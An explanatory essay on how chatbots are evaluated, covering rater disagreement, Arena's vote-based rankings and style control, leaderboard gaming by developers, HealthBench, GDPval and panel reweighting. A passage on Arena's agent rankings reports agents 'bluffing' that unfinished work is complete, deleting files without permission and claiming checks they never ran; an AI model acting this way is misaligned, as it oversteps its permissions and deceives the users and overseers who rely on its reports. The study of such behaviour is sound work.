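Training before the ratings does not guarantee agreement either. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* discussed the scales and practiced together for 90 minutes before they rated 360 chatbot replies. Their reliability as individual raters was only 0.27 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities. They disagreed most about replies concerning hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where a wrong rating could do the most harm.

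The lowest figure, 0.09, was for how clearly a reply marked the limits of what a chatbot can do. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92 percent of replies a 2 because the replies did not explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would require averaging the ratings of 42 such psychiatrists. That average would be reliable, but it would reflect a compromise between different standards, and few of the 42 might hold that compromise as their own standard.

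Physicians who grade answers for OpenAI's HealthBench seem to differ less in their personal standards than the psychiatrists do. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians split in 22.5 percent of cases, giving an alpha of a little under 0.4. Yet differences in overall strictness explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. The physicians' standards may differ less because a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for personal standards than a broad five-point scale does.

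Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases in which graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| The question is ambiguous or leaves out facts | 28.0% |

The middle row is surprising. Perhaps physicians who know that the medicine is unsettled can agree that an answer should say so. An evaluator can address the problem in the bottom row by stating the child's age in the question. But these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain even with better questions.

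Borgohain and Mariathas are too pessimistic in treating as noise the 81.8 percent of variation in verdicts that neither the physician nor the criterion explains. Their model has no separate term for the answer under review, so the 81.8 percent also includes real differences between answers, such as whether they contained a warning. Most cases also had only two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would have contradicted their own verdicts.

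In one small study, *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size, then scored some of them again about three months later. Only 37.5 percent of the repeat scores matched the originals, and the rest differed by one point. The paper does not state the number of repeat scores, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight.

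Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then gave these to a small language model that predicted each expert's scores. Its predictions got worse for seven of the nine experts. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. But they wrote their criteria after the original scoring, so they may have described a standard they had not used.

A single agreement figure can hide how much of a dataset raters dispute. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalyzed six people's ratings of 400 messages that programmers had written to describe changes to their code. Agreement (alpha) on how well the messages explained the reasons for the changes was a respectable 0.69. But the ratings of half the messages differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and alpha for that half was only 0.40.

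Part of that drop is inevitable, because He and colleagues chose those messages for the disagreement among their raters. The same selection can make a model judge seem better than people on disputed items. When the researchers put a human rater in the model's place on another dataset, the human showed a similar lead. A fairer method is to use some raters to find the disputed items and others to measure agreement on them.

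### Disagreement as error or information

Borgohain and Mariathas borrow the idea of "noise", or unwanted variation in professional judgments, from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. On this view, it is a defect if the verdict on an answer depends on which physician reads it, and averaging is a sensible remedy. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* and Lin and colleagues argue instead that experts can disagree because they hold different but reasonable standards. In that case, averaging a 4 and a 2 produces a 3 that represents neither standard and hides the choice between them.

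The two sides disagree partly because they have different questions in mind. A physician who says young infants can safely drink water is making a factual error, even if sincere. But raters can disagree about whether every reply about mental health should repeat that it comes from an AI because they weigh clarity against warmth differently, and more ratings will not settle that disagreement.

Even in the second case, the company can turn much of the disagreement into questions of fact. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on whether a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and whether it suggested professional help. The company then has to decide openly which of these a good reply must do, since otherwise the answer depends on which psychiatrists it happened to hire.

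Agreement statistics alone can't show whether raters made errors or applied different standards. The two trained raters who judged endorsement for Chi and colleagues agreed only weakly, and they may have been careless or may have had different ideas of what counts as taking someone's side. An evaluator can find out by asking raters to judge the same replies again later and explain their verdicts. A rater who keeps changing their mind adds noise, but one who gives the same verdict for the same reason probably has a standard worth knowing about.

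### A pilot before the main evaluation

An evaluator can find most of these problems with a small pilot before paying for thousands of ratings. Narayanan's trial run on 100 summaries showed roughly the same pattern as the full set of 1,600. Putting 25 questions to each of four chatbots would give 100 answers.

1. Have lay raters and experts judge the same answers, with at least three people from each group on every answer. They should work alone, with the same instructions and the same facts about the person asking, and without knowing which system wrote what. A few answers should contain planted errors, so that some verdicts have a known right answer. When *LongEval* (2023) tested raters this way on summaries, crowd workers were right 62 percent of the time, and freelancers with experience in professional writing were right 90 percent of the time.

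2. Keep every label separate, with a record of who gave it, which group they belong to and whether they had seen anyone else's score. If raters discuss their verdicts and change them, save the new scores beside the old ones. An evaluator who stores only averages can't do any of the remaining steps.

3. Check agreement within each group, then between the groups. Calculate alpha for each group, and compare the correlation between the two averages with the highest value their reliabilities allow, as in the SummEval example. With 100 answers, luck can move a correlation near zero by about 0.2 in either direction, which is still precise enough to tell 0.04 from 0.81. When comparing one person with their own group, leave that person's ratings out of the group's average.

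4. Check whether each group separates the systems. With four systems and 100 answers, random scores would give an η² of about 0.03. To see whether a result is clearly above chance, shuffle the scores among the systems a few thousand times and count how often the shuffled η² is as large as the real one. A low value may simply mean that the systems are equally good, so one of the four should be a plainly weaker model. A high value is no proof of validity either. In SummEval, some systems wrote much longer summaries than others, so a panel that merely rewarded length would have separated them well.

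5. Read the answers on which raters disagree, along with their reasons. If someone overlooked a sentence, clearer instructions or another rater may be enough. If raters guessed differently about the person asking, the question needs more facts. If lay raters liked an answer because it was short and physicians rejected it because it left out a warning, the groups were judging different qualities, and the evaluator should score brevity and safety separately.

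## Choosing where the questions come from: public voting or expert-written tests

An evaluation's result depends on who supplies the questions as well as on who judges the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b on prompts that the public had typed into its voting website. A language model judged the answers to 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4's win rate was 97 percent on programming games in Python but 53 percent on film recommendations. An evaluator who collected only requests for film recommendations would have found the two models about equal, even with better judges.

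Public questions show what people want to know and how they phrase it, but they come without an answer key. Specialists can write the criteria for a good answer along with each question, and they can make sure that the test includes rare emergencies. They can't include questions that never occur to them, though. Few pediatricians writing a test would think of "How do you get playdough out of a child's ear?", one of the search queries that Draelos and colleagues put to chatbots.

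### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known source of public questions is Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now simply Arena. Chiang and colleagues and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describe how its main mode works:

1. A visitor types any prompt they like. The site doesn't suggest one.
2. Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B".
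3. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad.
4. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker, since these could give the answer away.
5. A computer fits a rating to every model from all the votes.

The voters are therefore participating users.

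The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which MedArena also uses. Arena converts the models' strengths to a scale of points like the one for chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, its chance of winning a matchup is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64 percent. With a lead of 20 points, the chance is 53 percent, so a model can rank several places above another and still lose nearly half of their matchups.

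Small gaps like this take many votes to detect. An evaluator would need about 2,400 direct votes between the two models to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 20-point lead from a tie. That is more than clinicians had cast on MedArena for all its models combined. Arena had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and its *$100M in eight months*, from June 2026, reports more than 82 million, far more than any panel of specialists could cast.

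The formula can rate two models that were never compared directly by using their results against common opponents. Chiang and colleagues also calculated a margin of error for each rating. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin lies above its own, so models that the votes don't clearly separate may share a rank.

However, the model gives each chatbot a single strength, although GPT-4's lead over Llama was very large in programming and very small in films. The overall rating therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, coding and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only 1 percent. The prompts came in more than 100 languages, but 77 percent of the conversations were in English and 5 percent in Chinese, with every other language below 2 percent. Chiang and colleagues expected most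 voters to be hobbyists and researchers, so even a wide range of topics may not match what the general public asks.

### How the votes compare with a closer reading

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 "battles" comparing GPT-4 Turbo with either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two experts judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

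The voters agreed with the experts 73 to 83 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo was much the stronger model in both pairings, and every judge preferred it at least 76 percent of the time. Judges who favor the same model that often will agree a great deal by chance:

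| Judges | Llama-2-13b battles: agreement | Expected by chance | GPT-3.5 Turbo battles: agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 73% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 78% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% | 79% | 76% |

The chance figures are calculated from how often each judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo. They are rough because they ignore ties, but the agreement looks much less impressive beside them. In the battles with Llama, the voter's choice barely helped predict the first expert's, beyond the fact that both usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. The experts' choices were little better at predicting each other in the battles with GPT-3.5.

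This doesn't make the ranking wrong, because everyone put GPT-4 Turbo first and individual mistakes cancel out over thousands of votes. But picking the better of two such unequal models is easy, so the check can't show whether voters would rank two good models correctly.

The "experts" were graduate students at Berkeley. On medical or legal questions, most of them would count as lay raters with a search engine and a few extra minutes. The comparison therefore shows what more care adds to a verdict, but very little about the effect of training. Chiang and colleagues think voters disagreed with the experts mostly because the voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, which a careful reader without training can often catch.

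Surge AI judged the votes far more harshly. Its staff analyzed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52 percent of them. Surge sells evaluation by paid human workers, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with free votes. It also doesn't report who its judges were, how it chose the votes, what criteria the judges used, how it counted ties, or how often the judges agreed with one another.

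Without these details the figure is hard to interpret. If every vote had named a winner, tossing a coin would have produced about 50 percent disagreement. Taken at face value, the audit implies that votes contain no information about quality, which is difficult to believe because voters clearly preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the weaker models. Surge may have looked at closer contests, or at votes it already suspected. It also gives no measurement to support its claim that voters skim for two seconds.

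Surge's examples are more persuasive than its percentage. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). The voter presumably knew better than anyone what they wanted to bake, but that didn't help them spot the error.

### Length, formatting and flattery

According to Surge AI, the quickest ways to climb the leaderboard are to pad the answer, add bold headers and bullet points, add emojis, and flatter the user. Length and formatting probably work because they usually go along with quality. A long answer is more likely to contain what the voter wants, and headers make it easier to find. Developers can exploit this, especially when voters can't check the facts.

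*Style control* tries to remove this effect by statistics. It adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in formatting)

Here *s* is a model's strength, as before. Arena estimates how much length and formatting sway voters in general, then ranks the models by *s* alone. When it introduced the method in August 2024, length mattered far more than headers, lists or bold text, with a coefficient of about 0.25 per standard deviation. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was longer by one standard deviation would win 56 percent of the time. This advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than twice the 20-point lead in the earlier example.

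Style control can correct too much or too little. If a model writes longer answers because it explains things that others leave out, style control takes away credit the model deserved. It can also miss flattery, because the original measures covered only length, headers, lists and bold text. Chi and colleagues' lay raters often failed to notice when a reply took the user's side in a quarrel, and such a reply need not be longer or use more bold text than others.

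In April 2025, Meta showed how high a developer could rank by tuning a model to win votes. It entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which took second place on Arena. According to Surge, this version answered "what time is it?" with a bulleted list of options, bold text and emojis, and never gave a simple answer. Meta released a different version for the public to download, which ranked around 32nd when Arena tested it.

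The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the emojis alone. The more basic problem for anyone choosing a model was that they couldn't get the version that ranked second.

### Private tests and unequal exposure

Arena let companies test unreleased models under false names and did not require them to publish every score, so a company could publish only its best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed data from about two million battles involving 243 models, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4.

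Even if all the variants were equally good, the best score would be too high, because it would be the one that random error raised most. One of the scores in the dispute had a margin of error of ±27 points, which implies a standard error of about 14. With that much error, the top score among 27 equally good variants would be about 28 points too high on average.

Arena replied that this luck soon disappears because a released model keeps collecting fresh votes. It calculated that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, then shrinks toward zero. With an 11-point lead, a model would win about 52 percent of matchups instead of 50 percent. Arena also said that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere, where several members of Singh's team worked, test nine unreleased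 models since January 2025. It promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

Arena seems to be right about luck, but variants also differ in other ways, such as how chatty they are. If a company tries 27 personalities and releases the one that voters like most, fresh votes will confirm the choice. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable for buyers who want the model that people like most, but more private tests also give the developer more chances to find a style that hides wrong answers, which is a problem for buyers who want correct ones.

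Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 percent. Arena responded that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Appearing more often makes a model's rating more precise without raising it, but developers can learn from the extra prompts and votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as the judge, so the result can't show with certainty how people would vote. That is correct, but the prompts come from Arena's users, and a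 model trained on similar ones has an advantage that may not carry over to other people's questions.

Most of this dispute could have been avoided if companies had been required to publish every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend. An evaluator inside a company faces the same temptation to report only the best score, on a smaller scale. Anyone who tries 20 versions of a chatbot on the same panel should retest the best-scoring version with new questions and new votes before quoting its score.

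### What Arena measures besides votes

Arena has since added several rankings that address some of these complaints. One, from late 2025, uses only votes on expert-level prompts, though Arena doesn't check the voters' credentials. People who can write such prompts probably know the subject better than most, but they may still be asking about the part they don't know.

In July 2026, Arena began to check facts directly. Its software takes a random sample of battles and extracts each claim verifiable on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle". Users can choose a leaderboard in which these results count for 25 percent of the score and votes count for the other 75 percent.

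In ordinary text conversations, 87 percent of the claims were true. Answers contained five checkable claims on average, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. The models that people preferred were only slightly more factual than the others. When factuality is given more weight in the ranking, OpenAI's and xAI's models keep their place or rise, Anthropic's and Google's keep theirs or fall, and some others fall sharply. This is much better evidence that votes miss errors than Surge's audit, because it covers about 130,000 text battles and Arena has published the method. The fact-checkers are also models, though, so a mistake they share with the chatbots would go unnoticed.

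An average also gives every claim equal weight. Suppose a reply about a constipated baby makes nine true claims about fiber and one false claim about giving water. It would score higher than a reply with four harmless claims, one of them slightly wrong. A reply with no false claims would lose no points for failing to ask the baby's age. A physician would still have to judge which errors and omissions matter.

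Votes also suit short answers better than long jobs. In Agent Mode, a model can run commands, edit files and search the web, and the user may never see most of what it does. Arena therefore assigns models to sessions at random and compares the outcomes. It measures the effect of choosing a model as the average outcome of that model's sessions minus the average across all models. Random assignment matters because users might otherwise save their hardest jobs for the best models.

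The first version of this ranking combined five outcomes. Three depended on the user: whether they marked the task a success, praised the agent more than they complained, and accepted its corrections. The other two came from the computer's records: how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist. Arena changed the definitions in November 2026, and its *Coding Index* (2026) drew on more than a million sessions that month.

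Agents can still mislead the users who judge them. Arena describes agents that present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If a user reads that all the tests have passed and clicks "approve", the session counts as a success even if the agent ran no tests.

In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which measures how well models do what people intend. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Newer generations did better, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. Voters can hardly punish behavior like this, because they can't tell a false report of success from a true one without comparing it with the record of what the agent did.

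Users sometimes even prefer the worse model. A person who wants help with a scam, for example, will prefer the one that provides it. For a safety ranking released in December 2026, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each of 15 open-weight models received every request five times in a sealed-off computer environment. The requests again came from the public, but other models, rather than the users who had typed them, judged whether the tested model had helped. On average, the models complied in 15 percent of runs, but they complied at least once in five attempts with 28.8 percent of the requests.

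### Tests that specialists write

HealthBench relies on specialists to define a good answer. For its 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. However, language models generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians considered important, and others came from physicians who were trying to make a chatbot fail.

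Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a model judge decides which ones a reply meets:

score = points from all the criteria met / points available from the desirable criteria

Suppose the criteria for the constipation question gave 8 points for asking the child's age, 4 for suggesting when to see a doctor, and −10 for recommending water to a young infant. A reply that only suggested when to see a doctor would score 4 out of 12. If it also recommended the water, it would score −6. But if no physician had thought to include a criterion about water, the dangerous reply would score the same as the harmless one.

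OpenAI also released two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that models did badly on. HealthBench Consensus keeps only 34 criteria that several physicians agreed on, which makes it more dependable but less detailed.

Because physicians decided which situations mattered, HealthBench has many emergencies and cases in which a chatbot should ask for more information. A random sample of public questions might contain very few of either. But simulated users tend to write less ambiguous questions than real ones do, so HealthBench is most likely to lack questions that are vague, badly worded or slightly odd.

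GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers paid work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which span 44 occupations; 220 of the tasks are public. A task might be to produce a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan, often using supplied files. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which.

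GDPval is a much better test than Arena for a law firm that wants to know whether a model can draft a brief, but it is a poor guide to how well a model answers a tenant who asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit. GDPval's tasks come from professionals who know what the finished work should look like, whereas the tenant doesn't know which facts matter, can't supply the right documents and needs an answer in plain words.

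GDPval leaves out everyday questions by design, because OpenAI chose its occupations by their contribution to the American economy. It has no questions from people worried about a rash, helping their daughter with fractions or wondering how to apologize to a friend. An evaluator who adopts a ready-made expert test should check who asks its questions, because a test with excellent graders may still cover none of the situations in which people will use the chatbot.

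### Public questions with expert graders

Experts can judge the answers even when the questions come from the public. Draelos and colleagues took 91 of their 222 questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common search queries that Google published. They gathered the other 131 in a similar way, mainly to add questions about children's and women's health. Most questions, such as "How do you fix numbness?" and "How do I get rid of my headache?", were short and left out nearly everything a doctor would want to know. The researchers typed them into the chatbots' public websites without further instructions. Fifteen physicians, matched to the questions by specialty and interest, then graded the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

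The playdough question shows what this combination can find. A specialist might never have asked it, and many lay raters would have seen nothing wrong with the chatbots' answers. GPT-4o suggested gently shaking the child's head with the ear facing down, and Llama suggested tweezers. The physician objected that shaking can injure a child's head or neck, or an infant's brain, and that nobody should put tweezers in a child's ear.

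The physicians considered between 21.6 percent (Claude) and 43.2 percent (Llama) of each chatbot's replies problematic. All four chatbots failed the same nine questions, including how to treat hypothermia and what to do about bleeding in pregnancy. The most common fault was not asking for information that a safe answer depended on. The rarest was poor writing, which hardly ever occurred, though it is the fault a lay panel would have been best at finding.

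The physicians had time for only one verdict per reply, but a second physician could have partly checked their strictness by grading the replies to 22 randomly chosen questions. This would have added about a tenth to the work and given the researchers at least a rough measure of disagreement.

The percentages also apply only to the questions that the researchers selected. They left out requests for general knowledge, such as whether adults can catch hand-foot-and-mouth disease from a child, because mistakes seemed more dangerous in replies to requests for advice. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes it harder to estimate how common they are. Draelos and colleagues nonetheless apply Claude's 5 percent rate of unsafe replies to an estimated 43 million medical questions a month, and get more than two million unsafe replies. This assumes that people's questions are on average as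 risky as those in the study. They are probably less risky, though people may also ask chatbots longer and more personal questions than they type into a search engine.

An evaluator with access to a chatbot's own conversations can do better by drawing questions from them at random, with the users' permission and without their names. Arena's prompts could be used the same way for chatbots in general. Physicians could grade a sample of Arena's medical battles, and comparing their verdicts with the votes would check the voters in a way that the Berkeley students could not.

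Random sampling is a bad way to find rare dangers. If one question in 1,000 describes an emergency, a random sample of 200 has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. Specialists should therefore write some extra questions about emergencies. The evaluator should report the results on these separately, because including them in the average would weight emergencies as if they were far more common than they are.

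## Recruiting and weighting lay judges so that they represent the users

Even if the questions are a random sample of what users ask the chatbot, lay judges' ratings of the answers reflect the judges' own preferences, which may differ from the users'.

### Voters, panelists, users and the public

Lay judges can come from several populations. Volunteers vote on sites such as Arena because they want to try out chatbots. Panelists sign up with a company that pays them to take part in studies. Users are the people who type questions into the product itself. The general public also includes people who don't use chatbots.

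Outsiders know very little about Arena's voters. The votes it has released don't include anyone's age, sex, country or education. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that the language of the prompt is the only information about the voter. The topics of the prompts give another clue. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30 percent of the prompts concerned software or AI. They conclude that developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented, which seems likely. Many voters were also testing the models. About 205 prompts asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and more than 1,000 were just greetings, though voters still picked a winner in 79 percent of the greeting battles.

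Paid panels are better documented. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, knows its members' age, sex and ethnicity, so researchers can set quotas. But Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found that most Prolific members outside the United States and Britain live in Europe and North America. The researchers tried to correct for this by recruiting through 33 country-specific studies, but their 1,500 participants, who came from 75 countries, were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

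Panelists may also adopt new technology earlier than most people. At the end of 2023, 84 percent of PRISM's participants had used a language model, while the Pew Research Center (2026) reports that only 18 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT that year. PRISM also counted models built into other products, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

ChatGPT's users have become more like the general public. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names make up over half of the users whose gender it can infer. Users under 35 still send the largest share of messages, but older users' share is growing. In the United States, 61 percent of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19 percent of those 65 and over. AI use also differs by education. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) summarizes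 Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which 30 percent of adults who had not finished high school lived in a household that had recently used AI, compared with 46 percent of those with only a high school diploma.

The public is the easiest population to describe because the census covers it. But the Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that only about half of American adults use chatbots, so a perfectly representative sample of the public would contain about as many non-users as users.

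### A panel in 22 groups

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, a leaderboard that uses paid panelists instead of anonymous volunteers. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to such panels, so they have a commercial reason to show that volunteers' votes are misleading. However, they have released their data, and Khalaf and colleagues have used it in their own work.

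HUMAINE recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. It divided each country by age (three groups), ethnicity (four) and politics (three groups in the United States, five in Britain), which makes 22 overlapping groups. Participants chose a topic and talked to two of 28 anonymous models side by side for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on five dimensions:

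- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

Every message went to both models. This keeps the comparison fair, but it can hide the benefit of a good question. If only one model's answer includes a question about a child's age, the parent's reply still gives the age to both models.

To analyze the votes, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups. A model's strength now depends on who is judging:

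strength for this person = overall strength + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

A model that young people like gets a positive adjustment for the young and a negative one for some other age group. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. To estimate the result for a whole population, the researchers average the adjustments using census weights, so a group that makes up a tenth of adults counts for a tenth, however many of its members took part. (Neither country's census asks about politics, so those weights need another source.)

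Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age affected the ranking most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth.

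Some of this movement is noise. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in votes could move them several places. The panel's 119,890 judgments also came from only about 24,000 comparisons, with five verdicts each. Spread over the 378 possible pairs of 28 models, that is an average of 63 comparisons per pair and perhaps 20 in each age group. But noise should have affected the results for ethnicity and politics at least as much, because they split the participants into more groups. The finding that age matters most is therefore more trustworthy than any particular model's rank among the over-55s.

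It is less clear that older and younger people have different tastes, because participants chose their own topics. In PRISM, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Topics can't explain every difference in ratings, though, because Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, also rated answers differently.

PRISM had already shown that rankings depend on who judges. Of 21 models, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Some of these shifts are probably noise, because random samples of 100 people also disagreed a good deal about which of the top ten models was best. The models were instructed to keep their replies to 50 words, so the results are a poor guide to longer answers. Researchers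 still use the data, for instance in *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on tailoring models to individual users.

HUMAINE's participants declared a tie 65 percent of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 percent when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. Another possibility is that participants couldn't see the differences, as lay raters often can't. In any of these cases, a more representative panel would not have produced a clearer verdict on safety.

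### Reweighting the votes

An evaluator who already has votes from the wrong mix of people can partly correct the result by *post-stratification*, which reweights the votes so that each group counts in proportion to its share of a target population:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the voters

Suppose 1,000 people compare models A and B. The figures are invented:

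| Age group | Votes | Share of voters | Prefer A | Share of target population | Weight per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 800 | 80% | 60% | 28% | 0.35 |
| Middle-aged | 150 | 15% | 48% | 34% | 2.27 |
| Older | 50 | 5% | 35% | 38% | 7.60 |

Counted equally, the votes favor A:

0.80 × 60% + 0.15 × 48% + 0.05 × 35% = 57%

Weighted to the target population, they favor B:

0.28 × 60% + 0.34 × 48% + 0.38 × 35% = 46% for A

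Nobody changed their mind. The raw result mostly reports what young people think, and they are the only group that prefers A.

The correction has a cost, because each of the 50 older voters now counts as much as 22 young ones. If a few of the 50 had voted differently, the total would have moved noticeably. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many equally weighted votes would give the same precision:

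effective number of votes = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,757, so the effective number is 1,000,000 / 3,757, or about 266. The margin of error grows from about three percentage points to six. A's true share could then plausibly lie between 40 and 52 percent, so the weighted votes no longer show a preference for A, but they don't establish one for B either.

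Recruiting judges who match the users works much better than reweighting a sample that doesn't. Another 200 older voters would raise the effective number from 266 to about 690. If the evaluator had recruited 1,000 people in three equal groups from the start, the effective number after weighting would have been about 985. An evaluator who expects to need weights should therefore set quotas for the small groups before collecting votes.

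### What weights cannot repair

Weighting can't make up for a group that has no judges on the panel. An English-speaking panel, for example, can't represent people who ask their questions in Malayalam. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 health questions after five Indian health organizations suggested topics. One writer had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children and asked if it was true. Another asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue. A British or American panel would be unlikely to think of either question.

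But the writers were also an unusual group. They were between 19 and 36 years old, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They wrote questions about caring for elderly relatives, but no elderly person wrote any. Twelve of the 23 people who later judged the answers came from this group. The health organizations knew more about the people this group left out, because many of them work with poor or rural communities. They reported, for instance, that patients and caregivers like longer and more reassuring answers than community health workers do. But they stressed that their impressions could not replace hearing from users.

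**Differences within groups.** Weighting assumes that the older people who voted resemble the older people who didn't. A 70-year-old who spends an evening comparing chatbots may have more in common with a young programmer than with most people of 70. In the invented example, the 50 older voters preferred A only 35 percent of the time, and weighting multiplied their votes by 7.6. If older people in general were evenly split, A's share in the target population would be 52 percent.

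Finer groups help only if they contain enough people. HUMAINE's model adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can miss a preference peculiar to older Black conservatives, for example. When Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates, between 7 and 50 percent of the variation between groups came from particular combinations of traits, depending on the country and the pair of traits. Part of that is noise, because some combinations were rare. Only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK. HUMAINE's model also does not adjust for sex, education or income.

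**Unmeasured traits.** Illness and distress can matter more than age, but evaluators seldom record them. One in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support, according to the Pew Research Center. A panel that matches users' ages could still have too few people who are lonely, grieving or seriously ill, and weighting by age wouldn't reveal the shortage. Seriously ill people may be too tired to join a panel. Since the safety of an answer can depend on such circumstances, an evaluator of a health chatbot should ask panelists about their health and recruit some of them through clinics or patient groups.

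Weighting judges to match the users doesn't correct the mix of topics in their conversations. Health was the most common topic in HUMAINE, at 12.9 percent of conversations, but made up only 3.5 percent of the early Arena data that Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) analyzed in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. The two studies sorted topics differently, so the comparison is rough, but a health company can't assume that either mix resembles its own.

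An evaluator can reweight topics as well as people. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose which topics in Arena's data matter to them and recalculates the ranking. The result can differ greatly from the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried the tool. One, who was choosing a model for mathematics teaching, excluded topics too advanced for the students. Another ignored a model's 100 percent win rate because it was based on very few votes.

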